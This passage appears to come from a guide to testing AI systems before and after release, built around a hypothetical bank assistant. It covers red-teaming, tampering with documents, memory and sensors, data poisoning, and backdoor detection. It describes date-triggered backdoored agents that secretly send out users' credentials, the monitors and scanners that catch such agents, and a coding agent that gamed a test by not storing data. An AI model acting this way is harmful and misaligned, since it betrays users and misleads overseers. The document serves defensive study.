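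In a competition, the organiser pays for results instead of time. The $40,000 in prizes works out at less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of the staff, the platform and the models. Participants bring a wider variety of ideas than a small team can, but they test unevenly because they focus on where they expect to win. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with only small changes. Four of those families each came from a single person, and finding those four may account for much of the value of inviting 464 people.

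The bank could run the automated attacker on every scenario first, and then give its human testers the scenarios that withstood the attacker, along with the account tool, the document store and anything else that a program can't judge well. It would struggle to hold its own competition, because it would have to show strangers how its assistant works. It can still benefit from Gray Swan's competition, because Dziemian and colleagues offer to test models against their full set of attacks on request. The bank would learn far more from that than from the 95 attacks that anyone can download.

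## Tampering with data, models, tools and sensors

The people in Gray Swan's competition had to manipulate a working agent with words alone, but somebody who can edit the bank's refund policy doesn't need to. The real policy lets customers reclaim duplicate charges for 60 days. If an employee quietly changes this to 37 days, the assistant will politely and consistently refuse refunds to customers who are entitled to them, and will cite the right page when it does.

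### Why the overall score barely changes

Of the bank's 400 test cases, 20 are refund questions that depend on the altered page.

| Test cases | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 refund questions | 19 correct (95%) | 11 correct (55%) |
| The other 380 | 353 correct (92.9%) | 353 correct (92.9%) |
| All 400 | 372 correct (93%) | 364 correct (91%) |

All eight new failures involve duplicate charges between 38 and 60 days old. The change does not affect newer charges or charges the policy never covered.

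The original score had a 95% interval of 90.1% to 95.1%, so a score of 91% looks like ordinary sampling error. It is also above the 90% the executive asked for. But if real calls resemble the test cases, 5,000 of the bank's 100,000 monthly calls depend on this page, and 2,000 more callers a month now get the wrong answer.

The arithmetic favours the attacker. If tampering affects a share $s$ of the test cases and lowers accuracy on those cases by $d$, the overall score falls by

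$$s \times d$$

Here that is 5% of 40 points, or two points. Tampering that affects one case in a hundred can't lower the overall score by more than one point, even if the assistant gets every affected case wrong.

Comparing the two runs case by case works better than comparing totals, but the assistant's answers also vary by chance between runs. Suppose chance alone turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. With the tampering, the bank sees 18 new failures and ten new passes. Chance would produce a split at least that skewed towards failures about 9% of the time, so a tester might ignore it. But eight of the new failures are among the 20 refund questions, where chance would explain about half a failure.

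The bank won't know in advance which page somebody has altered. Its testers should therefore record which documents, tools and stored notes the assistant used in each case, and report a score for each of these as well as the total. They should also store the reference answers separately from the live policy pages. If a program works out the answers from the live page, the test will count 37 days as correct and the score will stay at 93%.

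Some tampering doesn't affect the test score. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in the presence of a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase or date. If no test case contains the trigger, $s$ is zero. More random test cases help only if the trigger occurs in ordinary calls. If it occurs in one call in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. An attacker can also choose a phrase that no honest caller would use.

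### Who can change what

Before testing for tampering, the bank needs a list of parts that somebody could tamper with. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, give a general list for agents, which includes the instructions and constraints, the sources of information, the memory, the tools, the safeguards, the channel to human staff and the logs. The bank should add the names of the people and programs that can write to each one. Suppose that it built its input filter from a model it downloaded and trained further on old calls, and that customers can send in photographs of receipts. Part of its list might then look like this:

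| Component | Who can change it | What records a change |
|---|---|---|
| Rented model | Its developer | The version number, if the developer announces every change |
| Input filter's model file | The publisher, and two engineers at the bank | The date of the file |
| Input filter's training examples | The engineers, and contractors who label old calls | Nothing |
| Document store | 40 policy staff, and a former contractor whose account still works | A log that the same 40 people can edit |
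| Account tool | Engineers, and an outside software supplier | The code history, for the bank's own part only |
| Stored notes about customers | The assistant, and so indirectly any caller | The time of each note |
| Photographs of receipts | Any customer | The image file |

The list is useful even before testing. The bank can close the contractor's account that afternoon and move the log to where policy staff can't edit it. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, which show whether they have been altered. Without these, an attacker who changes the policy can also delete the evidence.

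A caller can get a false statement into the assistant's stored notes just by making it, because the assistant writes down what callers tell it. This is easy to miss in the entry for stored notes, since callers don't have permission to write to the assistant's memory and a list of permissions would leave them out.

### Behavioural penetration testing

An employee who edits a page he has permission to edit hasn't broken into anything, so a traditional penetration test would find nothing. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a wider criterion. An attacker has penetrated an AI system if, under a stated threat model, he can feasibly make it violate one of its *operational objectives*, which are the outcomes it has to preserve even under attack.

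The main example is an assistant that helps security analysts sort alerts. An outsider plants text in a web page or log entry, a technique called indirect prompt injection, to make the assistant mark a serious break-in as harmless. The assistant fails at its job even though the outsider hasn't touched the servers, passwords or model. To check for this, testers first run a known alert without the planted text and confirm that the assistant rates it as serious. Then they add the text, run the same alert again, and repeat both runs several times.

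A test case in this scheme has six fields. The bank might fill them in like this for the refund policy:

| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Adversary's capability | An employee who can edit the document store but can't change the assistant's instructions or tools |
| Initial state | An isolated copy of the assistant with the approved policy and working tools |
| Manipulation | The period for reclaiming duplicate charges changes from 60 to 37 days |
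| Expected effect | The assistant refuses refunds on charges 38 to 60 days old |
| Observed behaviour | Eight more wrong refusals on the 20 refund questions, in each of five runs |
| Objective violated | Customers receive the refunds that the approved policy allows |

The testers write down everything except the observed behaviour before they start. This keeps them from running an attack, finding something odd in a transcript and deciding afterwards that it was a security failure.

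Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes. Penetration is confirmed if the manipulation leads to the violation often enough to support the claim. It is conditional if this happens only in some configurations, such as when the search tool ranks the altered page first. If the assistant quotes the false 37-day limit but a separate check in the refund tool still applies the right one, the test has found a *behavioural susceptibility*, a weakness that hasn't yet violated an objective. A wrong answer with no feasible attack behind it is an ordinary model failure, which the accuracy testers should deal with. The last outcome is that the testers saw no penetration, which applies only to the attacks they tried.

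The scheme comes with a worked example but no experiment, so nobody knows whether testers who use it find more faults. Good penetration testers already report how a break-in affects the business, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge. The scheme also depends heavily on the list of objectives. If the bank never wrote down that customers should get the refunds they are due, a tester could classify 2,000 wrong refusals a month as only a susceptibility. But the scheme gives security staff a reason to test the refund policy page, which the traditional criterion did not.

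### Making the change, noticing it and undoing it

The testers set the false limit at 37 days rather than 30 because an unusual but believable number lets them trace their alteration. A label such as "security test" would also mark it, but might reveal the test to the model. If the assistant tells a caller about a 37-day limit, the information must have come from the altered page.

The testers run the 20 refund questions several times on the untouched copy, make the change, and run the same questions again, keeping everything else the same.

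The testers then check whether anyone would have noticed the change. The live assistant never uses the altered page, so the testers have to show the evidence to the people who would normally receive it. They can slip the change into the weekly list of edited pages that goes to the owner of the refund policy, and mix ten affected transcripts into the hundred that supervisors review each month. If the policy owner approves the list without opening it and the supervisors catch one of the ten transcripts, the bank learns that its human checks are weak. It may also learn why they are weak, for example because supervisors who look up the rule on the altered page mark the wrong refusals as correct.

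The testers also check whether restoring the page fixes the problem. They put back the approved version, rerun the questions and search the whole copy for "37 days". Suppose the assistant now gets 17 of the 20 right instead of 19, and twice mentions the false limit. The search tool probably uses an index of the documents that nobody has rebuilt since the page was restored. Without this check, the bank would think it had solved the problem after a real attack and would keep refusing refunds.

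### Documents, tools and memory

An attacker with access to the document store can change a page, delete one, or add one that contradicts the others. The bank can check for changes by comparing every page with an approved copy that policy staff can't edit. This works well for altered pages but misses an added page if the program compares only pages that exist in both places. It also misses a false limit that went through the normal approval process, because the approved copy contains it too. Requiring a second person to approve changes to limits and amounts makes it harder to get a false limit approved.

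A tool can fail because someone has changed its description or the software behind it. The model chooses a tool based on a short description of what it does, so an attacker who edits the descriptions can get the assistant to call the wrong one. In a test, the bank might swap the descriptions of two harmless lookup tools and see whether the assistant detects that the results don't fit the question. A program can compare the descriptions with approved versions every time the assistant starts, but this wouldn't reveal that a supplier had changed the software if the description stayed the same.

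The tool's output can also be false. The testers replace the account tool with a stand-in that returns an impossible fact, such as a charge dated before the bank issued the card. The assistant should stop and pass the call to an employee. False output is harder to detect when it is plausible. If the stand-in reports one parking charge when there were two, the assistant can catch the error only by checking a second source, such as the payment ledger. This check doesn't help if the ledger and the account tool read from the same database.

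Giving each tool the fewest permissions it needs, as Qi and colleagues recommend, limits the damage but doesn't make the balances true.

Memory is hard to test because its contents keep changing. Many agents keep notes from one conversation to the next, and a false note can influence calls for months. The testers might add a note to one invented customer's record saying that the bank has agreed to a $130 refund. They then phone as that customer, as a second customer, and as the first one again a week later. The assistant should look for the agreement in the bank's own records and ignore the note if it finds none. It should not mention or act on the note when the second customer calls.

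The bank can label every note with its source, so that the assistant treats "the caller said" differently from "an employee confirmed". It can also delete notes after a fixed period. Both measures can fail if the assistant summarises its notes. The summary may leave out the source and start a new retention period, and deleting the original note doesn't delete the summary. Statistical detection might sometimes help. *MemPoison* (2026) found that planted texts of one kind clustered apart from ordinary ones in the numerical form that software uses to search memory, but an attacker who knows about such a check can try to make planted texts look more typical.

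### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a system long before the bank owns it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anybody can publish. *Poisoning* means putting harmful examples into this training data, often to create a backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of a model's training data to poison it, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion *parameters* (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). Each model trained on about 20 *tokens*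 (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. To separate the effects of model size and amount of text, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in total, and tested the models on 300 pieces of text with and without the phrase.

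One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to create a reliable backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one token in 620,000. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had seen, and extra clean text did almost nothing to reduce their effect.

The same pattern held in *fine-tuning*, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. A smaller set of experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

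This study is strong evidence against measuring the threat as a percentage of the training data, but much weaker evidence that somebody could poison the model the bank rents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the pretraining experiments tested only backdoors that made a model produce gibberish or switch from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the safety training that developers do afterwards. In their follow-up runs, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The attacker also still has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing 250 of them.

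The bank can inspect the old calls it used to train the input filter, though not the data behind a rented model. Suppose there are 50,000 calls and a contractor has poisoned 250 of them. An engineer who reads 200 calls at random has a 37% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones, and may not recognise a poisoned call when reading it. Recording who labelled each call is more useful, because the bank can then compare contractors and retrain the filter without one contractor's work.

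The engineers can also test the process by tampering with it themselves. In an isolated copy, they add a few hundred marked examples that teach the filter to let through any message containing a made-up product name. They train one filter with these examples and one without, then compare the two on ordinary messages and on messages containing the name. If both filters score the same on ordinary messages and nobody reviewing the data objected, a real attacker could probably have done the same. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes similar exercises for leading AI companies, funded by the US government and run on separate computers with replicas of the training process. The exercises would begin with one or two volunteer companies and combine people who know how to break into networks with people who know how to attack models, since few people can do both.

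### Hidden triggers in downloaded models

The input filter's model came as a file from a public site. One danger is ordinary malware, because a tampered model file can run an attacker's program when somebody loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional malware scanning for this. The bank should also compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher lists, to check whether anybody has changed the file since publication.

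The fingerprint does not help if the publisher built the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents based on two small open models to behave normally until the system's date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents did the requested work and also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. The hidden action occurred in at least 99.6% of requests with the later date. In the main tests, the agents' replies never mentioned it.

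Ordinary tests wouldn't have found this. Poisoned versions of the larger model scored within 0.6 points of the original on average across 18 benchmarks, and safety benchmarks didn't separate poisoned models from clean ones either. The bank could check for this particular trigger by setting the clock in its test environment forward a year or two and running the usual scenarios. That takes little work and is worth doing, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor triggered by a customer's name.

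Watching what the agent does is easier. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects every tool call before it runs. A small, fast model screens all the calls and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. Among about 10,000 calls, the recommended version caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. But every malicious call contained the same command, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how well the monitor would catch a different attack. If the bank's assistant makes 500,000 legitimate tool calls a month, wrongly flagging 1.73% of them would produce 8,650 false alarms. The assistant has only a few tools and no reason to contact outside addresses, so it would be easier for the bank to block everything else.

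Other researchers look for the trigger inside the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the scanner that Microsoft announced. It relies on three properties of the backdoored models they studied:

- The models had memorised some of the examples used to poison them, and the right prompts could make them repeat fragments, sometimes including the trigger.
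- When the trigger was present, the models paid attention to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and their output became much less varied.
- A partial or garbled version of the trigger often worked too, so the scanner didn't need to find the exact phrase.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors led to a fixed output, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. That is a good result for a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code in varying ways, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in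 most but not all of six models.

Researchers have since questioned how general the three properties are. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. The evidence on inexact triggers is also mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger could set off the backdoors it examined, which agrees with Microsoft's findings. But Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger. An attacker can probably train a model to ignore inexact triggers, and a tester who relies on them would then find nothing.

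The check also has to be made when the trigger is in the prompt, because that is when Microsoft's warning sign appears. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how spread out the models' attention was on ordinary inputs and found the same average in clean and backdoored models, so testers can't rely on that average to detect a backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and look for the groups where the models' internal activity differs most. One of their suspect models recited a Voldemort quotation whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On a scale where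 1 means the most relevant groups all ranked highest, the method scored 0.78 for this model, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a meaningless marker, it scored 0.40 against 0.17.

The method gives a person a list of prompts to read, not a verdict on whether the model is safe. It works only if the prompts include something close to the trigger. The researchers had added a few groups of such prompts by hand, assuming that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on a problem that should be easier, since they already knew the harmful action and only had to find the circumstances that led to it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

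Every method that examines the inside of a model requires the model file, so the bank can run these methods on its input filter but has to ask the developer about the model it rents. The bank should assume that a scan can miss a backdoor, and should limit what either model could do if it had one.

### Cameras and other sensors

An attacker can alter the object in front of a camera, the camera itself, or the data on its way to the model. The fake fingerprint sensor in the National Research Council's book was an attack on the sensor. A customer who edits the amount on a receipt before photographing it attacks the object, and one who edits the photograph attacks the data. The bank's testers can try all of these with invented receipts. For example, they can photograph a receipt for $42.50, change the amount in the picture to $92.50, and see whether the assistant detects that the card record still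 shows $42.50. This check works well for amounts but fails for facts that only the receipt contains, such as what the customer bought.

A self-driving vehicle can compare its sensors with each other. If the camera shows an empty road but *lidar*, which measures distances with laser light, detects an obstacle, the vehicle should slow down. In a before-and-after test, engineers drive a route with normal sensors, then repeat it with one sensor altered. They record what the vehicle did as well as what the vision model detected, because missing a pedestrian matters less if the vehicle brakes anyway. Comparing sensors fails when the same attack affects several of them, or when the vehicle relies on one so heavily that it ignores the others.

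Vehicles can also share what they detect, so that one can warn another about a pedestrian behind a van. A hijacked vehicle could then report a car that isn't there or hide one that is. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested a method for detecting such false reports. When attacks involved a single object, the method detected about 87% of them for three of the four kinds of attack, but only 51% for the fourth. When attacks involved three objects, the figures rose to 94% and 77%, so smaller changes were harder to detect, as with the refund policy.

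This matters to armed forces because their opponents will try to deceive their sensors. *White paper* (2026), on bringing civilian research into defence, argues that tests under normal conditions provide no evidence of how a model behaves when an adversary is active. It suggests using simulators before fielding to search automatically for failures under conditions such as poor satellite navigation. That work has yet to cover deliberate jamming and false signals, which are its next steps.

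*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from the US military's research agency, DARPA, explains that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. These demonstrations may therefore be poor evidence of what would happen on a real battlefield. DARPA's SABER programme is to build a red team that attacks existing ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions, over 24 months.

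SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the plan. After four months of preparation, the teams spend nine months on self-driving ground vehicles. They run four exercises, first to establish how attackers and defenders perform and then to improve the attacks. They repeat this with drones, then write down the methods that worked. Like Majumdar and colleagues, the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants red teams to look beyond the model, in this case at the surroundings, sensors, data flow and communication links.

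Two details of the design would also suit civilian testers. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the red team must consider several sensors, because the ground vehicles carry colour cameras and lidar and the drones carry colour and thermal cameras. Fooling only one camera might not change what the vehicle does. DARPA will also give the attackers different amounts of information about the system, to find out how much their success depends on what they know.

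SABER doesn't appear to have published any results yet. In February 2026, the defence company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract to develop attack methods and tools for it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In its description of the programme, DARPA still calls the security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown".

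## Deciding on release and testing again after changes

By the end of testing, the executive has an accuracy score of 93%, a report that attackers broke four of 40 scenarios, and a list of faults the engineers haven't fixed. Supporters of releasing the assistant will cite the score and opponents will cite the attacks, and they could argue for weeks unless the bank agreed beforehand how each result would affect the decision.

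### Acceptance criteria

An *acceptance criterion* for a release states what the testers will measure, what result is good enough, and what the bank will do if the assistant falls short.

A threshold of 90% is still ambiguous, because it could apply to the score itself or to the bottom of its confidence interval. If the bank wants the whole 95% interval above 90%, the assistant has to get at least 372 of 400 separate cases right. An assistant with a true accuracy of 93% would pass only about 55% of the time, so the bank would often reject a good product. With 1,000 cases, the same assistant would pass about 92% of the time. The bank should do this calculation before it decides how many test cases to write.

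Critical scenarios need their own minimum scores. An assistant that failed all 20 fraud cases in a set of 400 and got everything else right would still score 95% overall. Researchers at Princeton recommend that agents meet minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before they go into use, and compare this to safety standards in aviation.

The bank's criteria and results might look like this:

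| Criterion | Result | If the assistant falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refund calls: the whole 95% interval is above 90% | 372 of 400 correct (90.1% to 95.1%): met | No release |
| Other people's accounts: no disclosure in 3,000 separate trials | None: met | No release |
| Broken filters: no unchecked reply in 40 staged faults | None: met | No release |
| False blocks: at most 0.5% of permitted requests | 0.3%: met | Adjust the filter, then repeat the attacks |
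| Forbidden refunds: attackers break at most one of 40 scenarios, with 50 tries at each | Four broken: not met | An employee approves every refund |
| Callers with English as a second language: at least 90% correct | 32 of 40 (80%): not met | Offer every caller an employee at the start, and test more cases |

The release is limited, so the assistant can answer questions and prepare refunds but can't pay them. The good scores in the first four rows don't change this.

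If a threshold turns out to be badly chosen, the executive should be able to change it, but only for a written reason that would have been just as good before she saw the score. The bank should then test the system against the new threshold with new cases.

### Open findings and who may accept them

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the bank has added its safeguards. Somebody has to decide whether this risk is acceptable, but it shouldn't be the engineers who built the assistant or a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

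If fraudsters made 500 attempts a month to get forbidden refunds and each success cost the bank $100, the estimated monthly loss would be $1,000 at the average success rate of 2%. If they used only one of the four weak scenarios, where the rate is 20%, the loss would be $10,000. The executive could reasonably accept either amount, since the money belongs to the bank and she answers for the losses, but she needs to see the larger estimate before she decides.

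Her written acceptance should include an expiry date and a condition that ends it early, such as losses above $15,000 in a month. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception can easily last for years.

She is in a weaker position to accept a risk to customers' privacy, because the customers haven't agreed to it and can't change their payment history after a leak. The bank could therefore rule that nobody may accept a critical finding, so the engineers would have to fix it or remove the function that causes it. The executive could accept findings graded high, and the call-centre manager could accept the rest.

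### The cost of waiting and the choice of a limited release

Testing costs money, and so does delay. Suppose the assistant saves the bank $5 for each of its 100,000 monthly calls. In the earlier example with common, less common and rare situations, failures cost $458,500 a month, and $400,000 of that came from the rare 2% of calls. The bank could wait another month, release the assistant for every call, or send the rare calls to employees:

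| Choice | Monthly savings | Monthly cost of failures | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release for every call | $500,000 | $458,500 | $41,500 |
| Send the rare calls to employees | $490,000 | $58,500 | $431,500 |

The limited release is much better than either alternative, provided the bank can tell which calls are rare. If it recognised only 80% of them, the gain would fall to $353,500, still much more than with the other two options. None of these figures includes the cost of a privacy leak, so they can't justify releasing an assistant that fails the second criterion.

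A bank can limit a release by giving the assistant fewer callers or less authority, and the two protect against different problems. If only 5% of calls go to the assistant, an ordinary fault will affect a twentieth as many people as it would in a full release. But a fraudster can keep calling until he reaches the assistant, which takes 20 calls on average. Removing the assistant's power to pay refunds reduces what he can steal.

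A *staged release* starts small and grows as results come in. If the system handles 1% of calls, or 1,000 a month, the bank has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case in a month of a problem that occurs in one call in a thousand. With 5% of calls, the chance is over 99%. The bank should set criteria for moving to each stage and for going back, as it did for the original release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends a similar graduated rollout, modelled on clinical trials, for studying how AI systems affect people's mental health.

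Staged release is usually a better use of time than months of further testing when failures do little harm and can be reversed. It is a bad way to look for irreversible failures, because real customers suffer the first ones. If the assistant fails a criterion that covers irreversible failures and the bank can't remove the function responsible, the executive should refuse to release the assistant.

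### The safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons for trusting the test results, which the results table doesn't include. Finding no disclosures in 3,000 trials is good evidence only if the trials resemble real attacks and nobody changes the account tool the following week. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The bank therefore couldn't simply reuse its call-centre case for a mobile app.

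The UK AI Security Institute helped write a detailed example, which follows its five-step process for evaluating safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that the safeguarded assistant doesn't raise this risk above a fixed threshold. Three claims support the conclusion:

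- The assistant could add a dangerous amount of risk only by helping novices along one particular route.
- The risk from that route stays below the threshold as long as the developer keeps the safeguards and follows its procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

Most of the work goes into the second claim. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each member gets the assistant to fulfil and how long it takes. Constant bans would disrupt the test, so the developer leaves the red team's accounts open and adds time to a member's total whenever a real user would have lost an account. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the bans.

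The developer then estimates how much harm the safeguards prevent. The yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ describes how much time people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is their chance of success after time $t$. The developer calculates this once for a world with the safeguarded assistant and once for a world with no assistant. The difference is the *uplift*, the extra harm the assistant causes. (The formula in the paper for a world with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which appears to be a misprint.)

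Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt. Eighty give up after 30 days and the other 20 after 100 days. Having to get past the safeguards turns 30 days of work into 100.

| | Success within 30 days | Success within 100 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28 |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 10% | 3.60 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0.2% | 2% | 0.56 |

The unprotected assistant adds 3.32 successes a year, and the safeguarded one adds 0.28. Safeguards that can be broken are still adequate if they waste enough of an attacker's time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and much of the evidence in their case is expert judgement.

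The safety case's weakest claim is probably that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month of identifying the problem. The safety case allows for a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. A novice's project takes a long time, so in the simulation the risk crosses the threshold three months after such a jailbreak appears, which makes a month for repairs look safe.

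But the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the one month starts only when the developer notices it. If attackers kept the jailbreak to themselves for ten weeks, the repair could come more than a week too late. The one-month claim is a promise, since the evidence offered for it is the developer's own policy. The three-month figure comes from example inputs and could be much shorter for a real system.

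This matters more now than it did in 2025. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Casper and Mindermann write that developers are distributing models with dangerous biological and chemical capabilities behind safeguards that people can consistently get around. Clymer and colleagues were therefore right to plan for safeguards failing suddenly, but when that happens, their argument depends almost entirely on developers detecting and fixing the problem quickly. They suggest that developers practise this before release. A developer could secretly give one team a working jailbreak and time how long the others take to notice and fix it.

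The bank couldn't use this argument for leaked account details even if its repairs were fast, because a leak takes only one call. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply when a few requests can do significant harm. The bank would do better to argue that the account tool can open only the record of the caller who has passed the identity check, that the assistant's documents and notes contain nothing about other customers, and that nobody can widen the tool's permissions without repeating the tests. An engineer can check the last claim by widening the permissions in the isolated copy and seeing whether the release process stops the change.

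### Changes that require new tests

The results apply to the version that the bank tested. These changes should trigger new tests:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model version | Everything |
| Instructions | The refund scenarios, attacks and false blocks |
| Permissions or tools | Every attack that could reach the tool, and the account checks |
| Policy documents or other data | The cases that depend on the changed pages, and a sample of the rest |
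| Filters or their thresholds | Attacks, false blocks and staged filter faults |

Such a table is easy to forget in a busy week. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, suggests that each test record should name the changes that require a rerun, the versions tested and the person responsible for repairs. The release software can then select the right tests automatically. One of Kota's example tests places a *canary*, a harmless invented secret, in a private document and fails if the canary turns up in an answer, a link or a tool call. The bank could run this test every night, because a program can check the result without human help.

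Replacing the model takes more work than any other change. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reports on an October survey in which the technology publication VentureBeat questioned people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year. Among these, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the change itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Performance held steady or improved for 55% of this group, while the other 45% had to either rework the application after performance fell or go back to the old model.

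The survey didn't cover why performance fell, but Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to one model and the next may behave differently. A better model can also be worse in one respect. AISI found in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

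The bank should therefore ask the developer to keep its model version fixed and to give notice before retiring it. The bank can run the replacement in shadow mode while the old version takes the calls. It should also keep the old version ready for a while after the switch, though going back won't remove any false notes the new version has written about customers.

### Failures and the regression suite

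A *regression suite* is a set of test cases that the bank keeps and reruns after every change. It should include the critical scenarios from the start and grow as people find failures.

The red team and the testers will find some failures, and the company will learn of others through complaints, repeat calls and the employees who take over from the AI system. Many companies would miss the failures that nobody complains about. In VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, a survey from June 2026, 51% of organisations monitored only whether their agents were functioning, and 23% automatically checked whether the answers were right.

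Suppose a customer complains that the assistant refunded the wrong one of two hotel charges. The testers recreate the call with an invented account, and a supervisor decides what should have happened. They run the case several times on the version that failed, because a test that never reproduces the failure can't show that a repair worked. Then they write a few variations with other shops and amounts.

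Before adding the case, somebody should ask why the original tests missed the problem. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a simple database about six times faster by no longer storing any data. The test values followed a pattern, so the agent could calculate each answer instead of storing it. There was a *requirement gap* because nobody had written down that the database must store what users give it. The predictable test values were a *model gap*, a difference between the assumed conditions and real ones. Fixing one gap wouldn't necessarily have fixed the other. In the hotel case, the bank may need both a clearer rule about confirming charges and more test accounts with similar charges.

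The pass rate on the regression suite doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary calls, since many of its cases were added because the assistant once failed them. Requiring every case to pass doesn't work well. If the suite had 500 cases and a healthy assistant passed each one 99% of the time, it would pass all of them in fewer than 1% of runs. The bank might require a perfect result over several runs on the critical cases and compare the pass rate on the others with the previous version's. When the refund policy changes, someone also has to update the reference answers, or the suite will mark correct refunds as failures.

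A company can release changes automatically if they pass the tests. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August, 32% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents already allowed this for some low-risk agents or changes. The share who expected to keep human approval rose from 20% in July to 42%. Kota writes that respondents in October who let agents make changes without review reported far more failures that testing had missed, although they may also have released more changes. For the bank, automatic release seems fine for a corrected branch address but much too risky for anything that affects payments.

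### Legal requirements and voluntary guidance

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making these practices compulsory. Its *high-risk* category covers AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as credit assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before they go on the market or into use. Article 9 also requires providers to manage risks throughout the system's life and to judge the residual risk acceptable. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned data. Neither article sets a minimum score. A substantial modification can require a new formal assessment.

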